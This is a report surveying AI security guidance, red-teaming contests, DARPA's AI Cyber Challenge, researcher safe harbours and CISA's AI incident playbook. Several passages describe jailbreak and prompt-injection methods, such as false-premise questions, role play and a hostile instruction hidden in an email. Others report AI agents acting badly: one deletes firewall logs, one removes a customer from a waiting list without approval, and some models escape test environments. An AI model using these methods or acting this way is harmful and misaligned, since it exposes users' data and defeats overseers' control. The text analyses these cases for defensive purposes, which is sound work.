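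Model files can also carry ordinary malicious software. Some common formats allow a file to contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. The Directorate cites research from 2025 in which such files kept appearing on popular sharing sites without triggering the sites' security checks. Formats that store only the model's numbers avoid this danger and rarely have significant drawbacks, so using them is one of the least burdensome measures in any of the documents.

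A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it learned in training. Someone who steals them gets the result of the developer's spending on chips, data and research, and can run the model where the developer can't monitor it. The NSA recommends encrypting the weights, keeping them in an isolated part of the network and requiring two people to act together for access. These controls mostly burden the developer's own researchers, who need the weights for their daily work. The NSA also advises developers to limit what the model's public interface returns, because attackers can work out some of a model's contents from its answers. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to keep them secret, but its users still need hashes or signatures to tell the real files from altered copies.

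The protection that model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the think tank RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, chiefly those of states, and level 5 covers their top-priority operations. RAND's researchers thought that level 5 was out of reach at the time and would need government help. The scale remains useful because it lets developers and governments state goals in the same terms. Google DeepMind used it in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. A recommended level is a target, and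 outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has reached it.

RAND was mainly concerned with people trying to get at a model, whereas limits on agents restrict what a model can do once it has access to other systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe one scenario in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. This sets off no alarm because the agent has permission to do all of it. If the agent had only been able to draft orders, the attacker could have done little more than write false drafts.

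The six agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity and only the access its task requires. The system should check permission at every action, since an approval given at start-up may be out of date an hour later, and a person should approve high-stakes actions. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This would probably limit organisations more than any other recommendation in the document, because it would rule out many of the jobs they buy agents for.

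Logs record what a system received, did and produced. They rarely prevent a first failure, but investigators can use them to work out what happened and whom it affected. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install security updates and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the evidence. The agencies therefore recommend that agents be unable to write to logs. Even intact logs can mislead, as in the purchasing case, where every entry would show a trusted agent doing something it was allowed to do.

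Logging is also a burden because agents produce so much to record, much of it repetitive. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that the volume of data had led developers to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test. The guidance published that month warns against relying on AI alone for this, and experts who spoke to the publication CyberScoop favour combining human oversight, technical controls and AI. Logs of conversations also contain private information, so they must be protected too.

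An incident plan sets out who may switch a system off, what will do its work in the meantime and how to restore a version that worked. The NCSC recommends keeping offline backups of critical material, and DSIT requires developers and operators to write and test their plans. In October 2026 the American agencies added that AI companies should have policies on when to shut down a model or test, and that senior executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. CISA's JCDC playbook covers what to report to the government. Planning limits the damage when the other practices have failed, but it requires time for rehearsals and a working fallback, either an older system or enough trained staff.

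### A hospital installs an AI assistant

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that answers patients' emails, looks up their records and books appointments. A supplier built it on an AI developer's model, and the hospital never has a copy of the model's weights. The table shows which practice would help most against each of six possible failures.

| Failure | Practice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A trial version that one clinic abandoned last year can still open patient records | Inventory | The hospital finds the connection and closes it |
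| A scheduling add-on contains malicious code | Provenance checks | Staff check where the add-on came from and try it on an isolated computer first |
| A thief tries to copy the model | Protection of weights | The developer has to stop the thief; the hospital can only ask about its security before buying |
| An email hides an instruction to forward other patients' records | Limits on access | The assistant can open only the sender's record, so it has nothing else to forward |
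| The assistant gives 12 patients the wrong instructions before a scan | Logging | Staff identify the 12 and telephone them |
| After an update, the assistant misreads medical abbreviations | Incident planning | The hospital goes back to the earlier version, and clerks answer email in the meantime |

The practices overlap. Testing the update before installing it, which the NSA also recommends, might have caught the problem with abbreviations before any patient saw it. Limiting access would also reduce the harm from the malicious add-on, if the add-on did not inherit all the assistant's permissions.

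A harder case involves no attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal achieved what the user had asked for, but the user had not explicitly approved it and the agent could not reverse it. If a patient asked for the earliest possible scan, a hospital's assistant might similarly cancel the appointment of someone much sicker. Filters for hostile text would not flag the request. The hospital could let the assistant offer unfilled appointments and leave every cancellation to a clerk.

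Human approval takes time, but the hospital can choose which actions require it. If the assistant handles 400 emails a day and a clerk needs 20 seconds to check each proposed action, checking everything takes more than two hours (the numbers are invented). If only 30 of the actions would cancel an appointment or send out part of a record, checking those takes ten minutes. The shorter check works only if someone has correctly decided in advance which actions are dangerous. But the longer check isn't necessarily safer, because a clerk who approves hundreds of harmless actions a day may stop reading them carefully.

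If the hospital followed the six agencies' advice strictly, it would not give the assistant access to patient records, because they are sensitive. The assistant could still tell people when visiting hours are. A hospital that wants the assistant to do more has to accept a risk that the agencies advise against, and the size of that risk depends largely on the limits on the assistant's access. The risk grows if the hospital later trains its own copy of the model on patients' notes, because attackers can sometimes extract training data from a trained model. The hospital would then have to protect the model's weights as carefully as the notes. Removing names and other identifying details before training would reduce the harm from a leak but would not prevent one.

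### Whether organisations follow the guidance

There is little evidence of how many organisations follow these practices, and none of the agencies appears to have published a count. The documents do reach people outside the technology industry, though those who receive the advice may not act on it. WaterISAC, the information-sharing centre for water utilities, told its members about the 2023 guidelines within days, in *CISA and UK NCSC Unveil Joint Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), and the American Hospital Association has the NCSC's guidelines on its website.

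Support for the British Code is also weak evidence of use. DSIT's plan for a code and a standard was backed by 80% of the 123 responses to its consultation, but respondents could back a voluntary code without committing to follow it. Estonia and Slovenia have adopted the ETSI standard as a national standard, but this is little evidence that companies use it, since national standards bodies in Europe are generally obliged to adopt every European standard.

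The limited evidence on AI companies' conduct is discouraging. Johnson reports that, according to cybersecurity experts, the test environments from which models escaped in 2026 lacked proper technical controls and outside monitoring. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had contributed to the 2023 guidelines, which included advice for providers to restrict an AI component's actions and monitor its behaviour. Those guidelines were mostly about keeping attackers out, and few people in 2023 were planning for a model escaping its test environment. Even so, the companies had the general advice and, if the experts are right, did not apply it to the environments from which models escaped.

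Many AI vendors also lack a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, which supports the same conclusion. DSIT requires anyone who follows its Code to publish a policy for receiving such reports. Many of those vendors may never have claimed to follow the Code, but publishing a policy is among the cheapest measures in it. Independent audits would give better evidence than either case, and the October 2026 guidance encourages AI companies to be more open to them.

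Critics doubted from the start that such general guidance would change much. When the 2023 guidelines appeared, SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called them "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security principles. Much of the advice is old, but it still applies because AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks and face many of the same attacks. Engineers who already know the principles, however, need to know how to put them into practice. DSIT heard this from many of the people it consulted and commissioned an implementation guide, according to its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

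A stronger defence of general guidance is that documents with more force adopt its wording. Five of the Code's 13 principles have headings copied word for word from the 2023 guidelines, including "Secure your supply chain" and "Document your data, models and prompts". The ETSI standard builds on both documents, as the trade association techUK notes in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The European standard came 25 months after the guidelines, which is quick for an international standard. Starting with advice that 18 countries had already agreed on probably helped.

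Contracts can use the same wording. DSIT recommends that organisations make sure any outside provider they choose follows the Code, and a hospital could make this a condition of purchase. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises organisations to prepare for stricter compliance expectations after the guidance on agents and to keep records of how they reduced their risks. Although the guidance is voluntary, a company sued after a breach might well have to explain why it ignored advice from the security agencies of five countries.

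The practices have made less progress towards becoming law. The Estonian edition of the standard, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), is not linked to any EU directive or regulation, so a company that follows it cannot assume that it has met its duties under the EU's AI Act. In the United States, the overlays could have the most direct effect, because federal agencies already have to use the catalogue NIST is basing them on. Private organisations could still use as many or as few of the suggestions as they liked. Until NIST finishes the overlays, a federal agency that installs an AI assistant must work out for itself how a catalogue written for ordinary computer systems applies to a model that can wrongly treat a patient's email as an instruction.

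## Public contests and the reporting of flaws by outside researchers, 2023 to 2026

Four months before the NCSC and CISA published their guidelines, seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the US government, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text of the commitments. The companies promise to use their own staff and outside experts to red-team every major new model, which means attacking it with permission to find its weaknesses. They also promise to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. To encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, including unsafe behaviour, they agree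 to offer bounties, contests or prizes, or to add AI to their existing bounty schemes for software flaws.

The promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they didn't cover GPT-4 or Claude 2, which the public was already using. They also didn't protect researchers who tested models uninvited, who could still lose their accounts or face a lawsuit.

### The 2023 contest at DEF CON

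A month later, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence invited outsiders to test AI models in the Generative Red Team challenge at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. The White House had announced the event in May, and its science office helped design the tasks (Mislove, 2023, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that the companies agreed to take part only after the White House became involved. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models, Microsoft also participated, and Scale AI provided the testing platform (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*).

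Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models on 21 topics. Each person had 50 minutes at a computer and chose tasks from a board. KQED reported that contestants earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. When contestants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation, and graders decided whether it counted. ITPro Today published the success rates for the 2,702 submissions.

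| What the contestant tried to make the model do | Submissions that graders accepted |
|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 76% |
| State false geography | 61% |
| Give false legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrect for bias, for example by praising a minority but refusing to praise the majority | 40% |
| Say that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

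Graders also accepted more than half the submissions in tasks where the model was meant to protect a hidden credit card number or stop contestants from taking control of a fictitious company's network. The most reliable method was to ask a question containing a false statement. One contestant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the model described Qatar's iron reserves, although the country is not a significant producer. The finding also matters outside hacking because ordinary users often make mistakes like this.

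The evidence on deliberate tricks is less clear. ITPro Today reports that the models mostly resisted well-known role-playing tricks, and that telling a model to ignore its instructions failed in all 580 attempts. But the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) lists role play among the most successful strategies. Perhaps the companies had trained their models against familiar role-playing tricks and contestants invented new ones.

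Contestants submitted only about one conversation in six, presumably the ones they thought had worked, so the percentage in the first row doesn't mean that chatbots got three quarters of all sums wrong. The graders also sometimes disagreed. When a model said that doctors have more value than people in other professions, some graders counted this as ranking human beings, while others thought it described only the value of the job to society.

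The results also could not show which company's model was safest, because the organisers hid the models' names from contestants and left them out of the data. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, and others products with extra filters. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, told CyberScoop that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like". The organisers planned to give the companies the data to help them improve their models, but outsiders could not hold any particular company accountable for its results.

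*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of six exercises including this one, found that crowds with little time look for harms that are easy to produce and may leave complicated ones untested. All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that such events let the public test finished systems but give it no say in those still in development. One security specialist they interviewed thought that much AI red-teaming was routine checking that companies should have done before release. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming focuses too narrowly on flaws in the model.

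The strongest argument for the contest is the variety of people who came. Carlos Moreno, who helps lead an arts organisation in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, an important figure in Oklahoma's early history. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist segregation laws. A company's own testers would probably never have thought to ask about him. But a developer cannot learn from one poor answer how often the model fails or what to change.

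### Formal flaw reports in 2024

At the sequel in August 2024, the organisers tried to turn such discoveries into reports that a developer could act on. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. The institute had published a model card, a document stating what the model was for and how well it performed. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* (Shea-Blymyer) compares the card to the nutrition label on food. A flaw meant a gap between the card and the model's behaviour, and the organisers deliberately filled the card with claims that no model could meet. A panel of the model's developers and their partners judged whether each flaw was important, well supported and inconsistent with the card.

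Many contestants came from computer security, where one working attack is enough to prove a flaw. With a language model, one bad answer may be due to chance. If a hypothetical card lists a filter as stopping 95% of harmful requests, one request getting through is consistent with the card, but 40 out of 100 would be good evidence that the card is wrong. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they described a single example of a known problem. Contestants were frustrated, so the panel began paying $50 for interesting single examples and kept $500 for systematic failures. Contestants then submitted many jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer complained about both decisions, learned to collect better evidence and won $2,350. In all, the organisers paid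 $7,400.

The platform recorded every prompt and answer, so contestants could not show the panel only the model's failures. The reports also helped the panel find a mistake of its own. OLMo worked with a separate filter, WildGuard, which should have guaranteed a refusal when it detected a harmful request. The event's version instead sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, and OLMo did not always comply. This supports NVIDIA's view that many problems come from the application around a model, though a contestant who saw only the final answer could not have known whether the model or the application was at fault.

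Another contestant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card implied OLMo was suitable for legal advice. The model gave such advice readily, and some of it was wrong or invented. The panel changed the card to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say this makes harm less likely among responsible users, which is fair, since a company building a product on OLMo can now see that it should not offer legal help. But the model itself did not change, so the revision does not protect people who never read the card.

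Judging the reports took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small scientific peer review, and the panel sometimes needed to consult lawyers or find out whether a chemical formula was dangerous. A developer with millions of users would receive more reports on more subjects. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers track which reporters have been reliable and prohibit any use for which they cannot judge reports. Few companies selling a general-purpose chatbot would welcome the second suggestion. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* nevertheless describes the event's emphasis on process and rigour as a step in the right direction.

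UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, and the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest in spring 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to carry out 44 kinds of harmful action, according to Gray Swan (2025). About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. The prizes totalled $171,800, less than $3 per success, although many of those successes must have exploited the same weaknesses.

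### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Unlike the contests in which people attacked AI models, the one that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025 had AI search ordinary software for flaws and try to fix them. DARPA's partner was ARPA-H, the equivalent agency for health, because hospitals depend on the same free software as everyone else. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in credits for their models, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, helped the organisers.

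DARPA planted flaws, which it called synthetic vulnerabilities, in real open-source programs. Each team built a system that had to find and patch the flaws without human help. The system could score by proving that a flaw existed, by patching it, by judging whether another tool's warning was correct, or by submitting several of these together. Teams that wanted prize money had to agree to release their systems to the public.

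Suppose DARPA had planted a flaw that made the free image library from the first section crash on a malformed picture. A competing system would first look for suspicious code. According to notes by CyberSecAI, the third-placed team had one language model read the code one function at a time and another read it in large pieces. The team also ran a conventional program that looks for common mistakes. As a backup, it used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes.

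The system would then try to make a picture that crashed the library. Competitors called such an input a proof of vulnerability, and it eliminates false alarms because the crash shows that the flaw is real. Next, a language model would write a patch. The system would rebuild the library, open the malformed picture again to check that it no longer caused a crash, and run the library's ordinary tests to check that normal pictures still opened. DARPA saw signs that finding a flaw in this way helps a system to fix it. The third-placed team also took a risk by submitting some patches for flaws it had not proved, up to two for each flaw it had proved.

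Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, and seven reached the final a year later. For the final, DARPA gave them 54 million lines of code and four hours of cloud computing each, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects | 5 | 28 |
| Challenges | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
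| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The final percentages are DARPA's corrected ones. On stage in Las Vegas, DARPA had counted 70 planted flaws, which gave 77% found and 61% patched, and those figures still appear in many news reports. The corrected figure of 68% patched is a share of all 63 challenges, the total given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws that teams identified. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

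The 18 real flaws are better evidence than the planted ones because nobody had put them there for a machine to find. Twelve were in Java programs and six in C programs. Maintainers independently found and fixed one of the C flaws at about the same time. The teams wrote patches for 11 of the flaws, all in Java programs. The semifinal's one real flaw was in SQLite, a widely used database (DARPA (2024)).

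DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and noted that bug bounties run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. However, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost per scored success, so the same flaw counts again for every team that proved or patched it. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. That overstates the cost to a real user, who would pay for only one search, because seven teams searched the same code. Even $5,000 would be cheap for a serious flaw, though neither figure includes the two years that teams spent building their systems.

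DARPA set aside $29.5 million in prizes for the whole contest, including $8.5 million for the final. MeriTalk reported that Team Atlanta won $4 million. The security company Trail of Bits won $3 million for second place with its system Buttercup, which wrote the contest's longest patch, at more than 300 lines (NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*).

DARPA released four of the seven systems immediately and said the other three would follow within weeks. It also offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software, with a limit of $10,000 per project. DARPA checked both what the teams found and how they dealt with the projects' maintainers. By the time this scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 pieces of software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

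Models released in 2026 have gone well beyond these results, and handling reports of flaws is now harder than finding them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI can now produce reports about open-source software at machine speed, but maintainers' capacity to check them, write fixes and release new versions has not kept up. The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, closed their bug bounty scheme for good after AI-written submissions pushed the share of genuine reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). In March 2026 the bounty company HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty because it could not keep up with the submissions.

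*Refute-or-Promote* also shows why DARPA was right to reward proof. In one of its experiments, more than 80 AI agents, some assigned to look for objections, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a serious flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Maintainers could reasonably refuse any report of a crash that doesn't include an input that causes it. AI developers cannot apply that rule so easily to flaws in their models, because the proof may be a hundred conversations, and collecting them may break the developer's own terms of service.

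### Legal protection for researchers

A contest gives researchers permission to test models for a few days. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the risks they face outside contests. The leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited getting around a model's safeguards, which is often the only way to test those safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account without explanation or appeal. To Longpre and colleagues' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he investigated whether its image generator copied other people's work. It gave no refunds, and the lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars.

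Researchers also worried about lawsuits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, lets companies sue people who use a computer system without authorisation. A copyright law lets them sue people who break technical locks on protected works. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Several companies had promised not to take legal action against researchers who found security flaws, but these promises mostly covered traditional problems such as break-ins to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

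Longpre and colleagues think these risks push researchers towards safer topics and make them reluctant to publish. Their evidence is mostly their own experience and conversations with colleagues, and they admit that it leaves out people who were too worried to start. This evidence shows that the problem is real but doesn't measure how much research has been lost.

Safe harbour proposals ask AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, report what they find promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. If they came across other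 people's private data, they would stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

The companies' main worry is that they cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal, since anyone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards, and that anything illegal would stay illegal. This is a good answer for lawsuits but a weaker one for suspensions, because the user may already have the instructions by the time anyone reviews the account. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or non-profits approve people in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This would also spare companies some of the cost of checking applicants, but it might exclude people like Moreno, who belong to no research institution.

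Companies also fear that published flaws will help attackers, and they have commercial reasons to avoid bad publicity. McGregor and colleagues support disclosure but accept that it can show attackers weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Delaying publication solves this problem only for flaws that a developer can fix.

In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues still found the wording ambiguous. Governments have mostly given advice, as in the 2023 guidelines and Britain's voluntary Code.

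Progress on a shared reporting channel has been faster. McGregor and colleagues called for one in 2024, and the site FLARE-AI now provides it. But neither FLARE-AI nor the 2015 Act gives researchers permission to test a model, so they still depend on each developer's terms.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 showed that two parties can read such terms very differently. Cathedral, a security startup, announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through business software that Anthropic used but other companies had made. Cathedral said the agents reached employees' details and internal messages (Fadilpašić, 2026, *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*).

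Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said the agents had exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the danger and breaking its bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research (Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

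Cathedral can argue that the test was realistic. Criminals do not limit themselves to permitted targets, and a researcher who does may never discover that the easiest way in is through a supplier. Contests aimed at chatbots also miss this kind of weakness. Whatever rules Cathedral broke, Anthropic now knows about a route into its systems that an attacker could have used.

Anthropic has good arguments too. The people whose details the agents exposed had not agreed to take part in research. A company can permit attacks on its own systems, but usually not on a supplier's. And if researchers can ignore the rules whenever they find something important, a criminal caught during an attack can offer the same excuse.

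The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose would not automatically have protected Cathedral. Their draft has the same kinds of limits as an ordinary bounty policy, including the duty to stop on finding private data. Cathedral would have a strong defence if its agents stopped when they first reached somebody's records and it reported the flaw. Its defence would be much weaker if they went on from the sales system to the personnel files to see how far they could get, even if the result was useful to Anthropic.

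The proposal would make more difference to who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues object to companies having the final say, and here Anthropic was judging people who had just embarrassed it. Cathedral is not neutral either, since a dramatic break-in is good advertising for a security startup. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also connects Cathedral to DOGE, the government cost-cutting project that Musk once led, and Musk's own AI company competes with Anthropic. The connection doesn't prove anything about Cathedral's motives, but it is another reason to want an outside referee with access to the agents' logs.

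Logs matter more when an AI agent does the testing. A person who opens a salary file by accident can close it and call the company, but an agent will stop only if someone has instructed it to. An agent working through a network overnight may copy thousands of records before anyone at either company notices.

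## The American incident playbook and who should run an AI threat exchange, 2024 to 2026

A company that finds an intruder in its AI systems often has to decide whom to tell before it knows what has happened. In 2024 CISA began rehearsing that decision with AI companies through JCDC, its group for joint planning with industry. The rehearsals led to a reporting playbook in January 2025. Six months later the White House called for a new centre to exchange warnings about AI threats, although companies were already setting up their own exchanges.

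### The two exercises of 2024

CISA held the first rehearsal, a tabletop exercise, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, on 13 June 2024. In a tabletop exercise, an organiser describes a hypothetical attack stage by stage, and the participants explain what they would do and whom they would call. This one brought together more than 50 specialists for four hours. The companies taking part included OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several small firms that sell protection for AI models, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. The FBI, the NSA and the Defense and Justice Departments joined them. According to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

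CISA at first disclosed little about the scenario except that it involved an attack on a system that used AI. Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, said it explored "threats we are seeing now", according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA later published the three-module scenario document, as WaterISAC told water utilities in *AI Preparedness/Resilience*.

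The main lessons were basic. Romans told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at each company after an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. The participants also needed a common vocabulary, because some of the AI companies were new to JCDC and had never worked with its older partners. Even the word "incident" needed explaining. Romans told CyberScoop that it could mean an attack on an AI system or on another system that an AI had created.

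Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, hosted the second exercise later that year at its San Francisco headquarters. By Scale AI's count, more than 90 experts took part, some of them from the financial industry. CISA used the exercise to test a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were installing AI, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The operators mattered because a bank, for example, is likely to notice an attack on its AI system before the developer does, and the developer may hear of it only if the bank reports it.

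Most of the participants' public comments were statements that CISA collected for its press releases, all of them praise. *Thoughts*, a short set of notes by Lucas, a specialist in AI security, is more useful. Lucas thought CISA had run the exercise very well and should hold more of them, but found "information sharing" too broad a description of the problem. The Justice Department and the Defense Department have different powers and want different data. A cloud provider may be in the same group as its customers, suppliers and competitors. Lucas suspected that companies already had enough channels and kept quiet because the risks of sharing seemed greater than the benefits, which is close to what Gordon and colleagues' model of two firms predicts. If so, a playbook can make reporting easier for companies that already want to report, but it will not persuade many others.

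### How a company would use the playbook

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025, six days before the change of president. CISA says about 150 specialists contributed through the two exercises. The playbook is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. CISA wrote it mainly for JCDC's partners but accepts reports from anyone.

Suppose a software company sells an AI assistant to law firms. On an ordinary day, CISA would like the company to share information about suspicious activity and trends, along with its own assessments and forthcoming research. The company might report that a group of new accounts has been sending the assistant strangely similar prompts. The prompts may be harmless, but if three other partners report the same ones, CISA can connect the reports.

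Then the company finds that the assistant has been sending clients' documents to an unknown address. A JCDC partner can email CISA's checklist to its JCDC contacts. It can also use CISA's encrypted web form, but should then email JCDC to say so. A company outside JCDC can write to the group's public email address. The sender chooses a Traffic Light Protocol label, and CISA shares the report only as widely as the label permits. Working attack methods that are not yet public go through a separate vulnerability form because they are too sensitive for the ordinary channel.

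The checklist has more than 50 items under nine headings. To judge how good the information is, CISA first asks whether the company saw the activity itself or heard about it from someone else, and whether it has confirmed an attack or only suspects one. Many of the other items would apply to any break-in, such as internet addresses, times and stolen data. The items specific to AI include the model's task, architecture and source, what the company knows about its training data, and any outside systems the model could access. For the law firms' assistant, that last item could be the most urgent, because it would show where else the documents might have gone.

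No company could fill in all of this on the first morning. CISA accepts incomplete checklists and encourages partners to share "early and often". A sensible first report might contain only the time, the unknown address, the model version and a note that the cause is uncertain. The company could send the hostile prompt and the model's response a day later, after removing the law firm's confidential material.

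CISA first triages the report by deciding how urgent it is. Its analysts then check the information, combine it with other reports and remove details that identify the sender. They may also enrich it with what they or their partners know about the same attacker. If one partner recognises the address from an earlier theft, for example, a report about one assistant becomes part of a larger investigation. CISA may call the affected companies together to compare evidence, and the analysts may return to an earlier step based on the results. Finally, CISA may publish a warning, share a way to detect the attack or offer the victims direct help.

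The playbook's fact sheet gives no deadline for any of these steps. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a stolen password and a poisoned data set take very different amounts of work. But the company has no assurance that CISA will tell it anything in return, and a company that receives nothing useful after its first report has less reason to report again.

### Two real incidents on the checklist

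The playbook includes two case studies. Both incidents also appear in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI that the non-profit MITRE maintains.

The first concerns Clearview AI, whose facial recognition tool lets police search a huge collection of photographs for a match. In 2020 an outside researcher found that the password-protected server holding Clearview's code was misconfigured to let anyone register for an account. The code contained keys to Clearview's cloud storage, which held copies of its apps and about 70,000 videos. It also contained tokens that gave access to the company's internal messages. An attacker with this access could have altered the training data so that the tool misidentified people.

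The second concerns PyTorch, a free toolkit that much of the AI industry uses to build models. Its experimental version, published every night, depended on a smaller component called torchtriton. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious component with the same name to the main public library of Python software. Installation tools gave the public library priority, so they fetched the malicious component instead of the genuine one. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the nightly version on Linux this way received a program that collected passwords, keys and other files and sent them to a stranger. The maintainers announced the problem on 30 December, told users to remove the toolkit, renamed the component and reserved the old name in the public library.

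The table shows roughly what Clearview and PyTorch's maintainers could have reported under each of the nine headings.

| Heading | Clearview AI | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A vulnerability | A confirmed attack |
| First detection | An outside researcher's report | Discovery of a public component with the same name |
| Weakness | Strangers could register on the code server | Installation tools preferred the public library |
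| AI systems affected | The facial recognition tool and its training data | Anything under development on an infected computer |
| People affected | Police users and people in the videos | Linux users who installed the nightly version that week |
| Broader impact | Wrong matches, if someone altered the data | Break-ins elsewhere with the stolen keys |
| Mitigation | Close registration and replace every exposed key | Remove the toolkit, rename the component |
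| Attacker | None known | A person who claimed the upload and called it research |
| Technical data | Records of who had logged in | The malicious file and the address that received the data |

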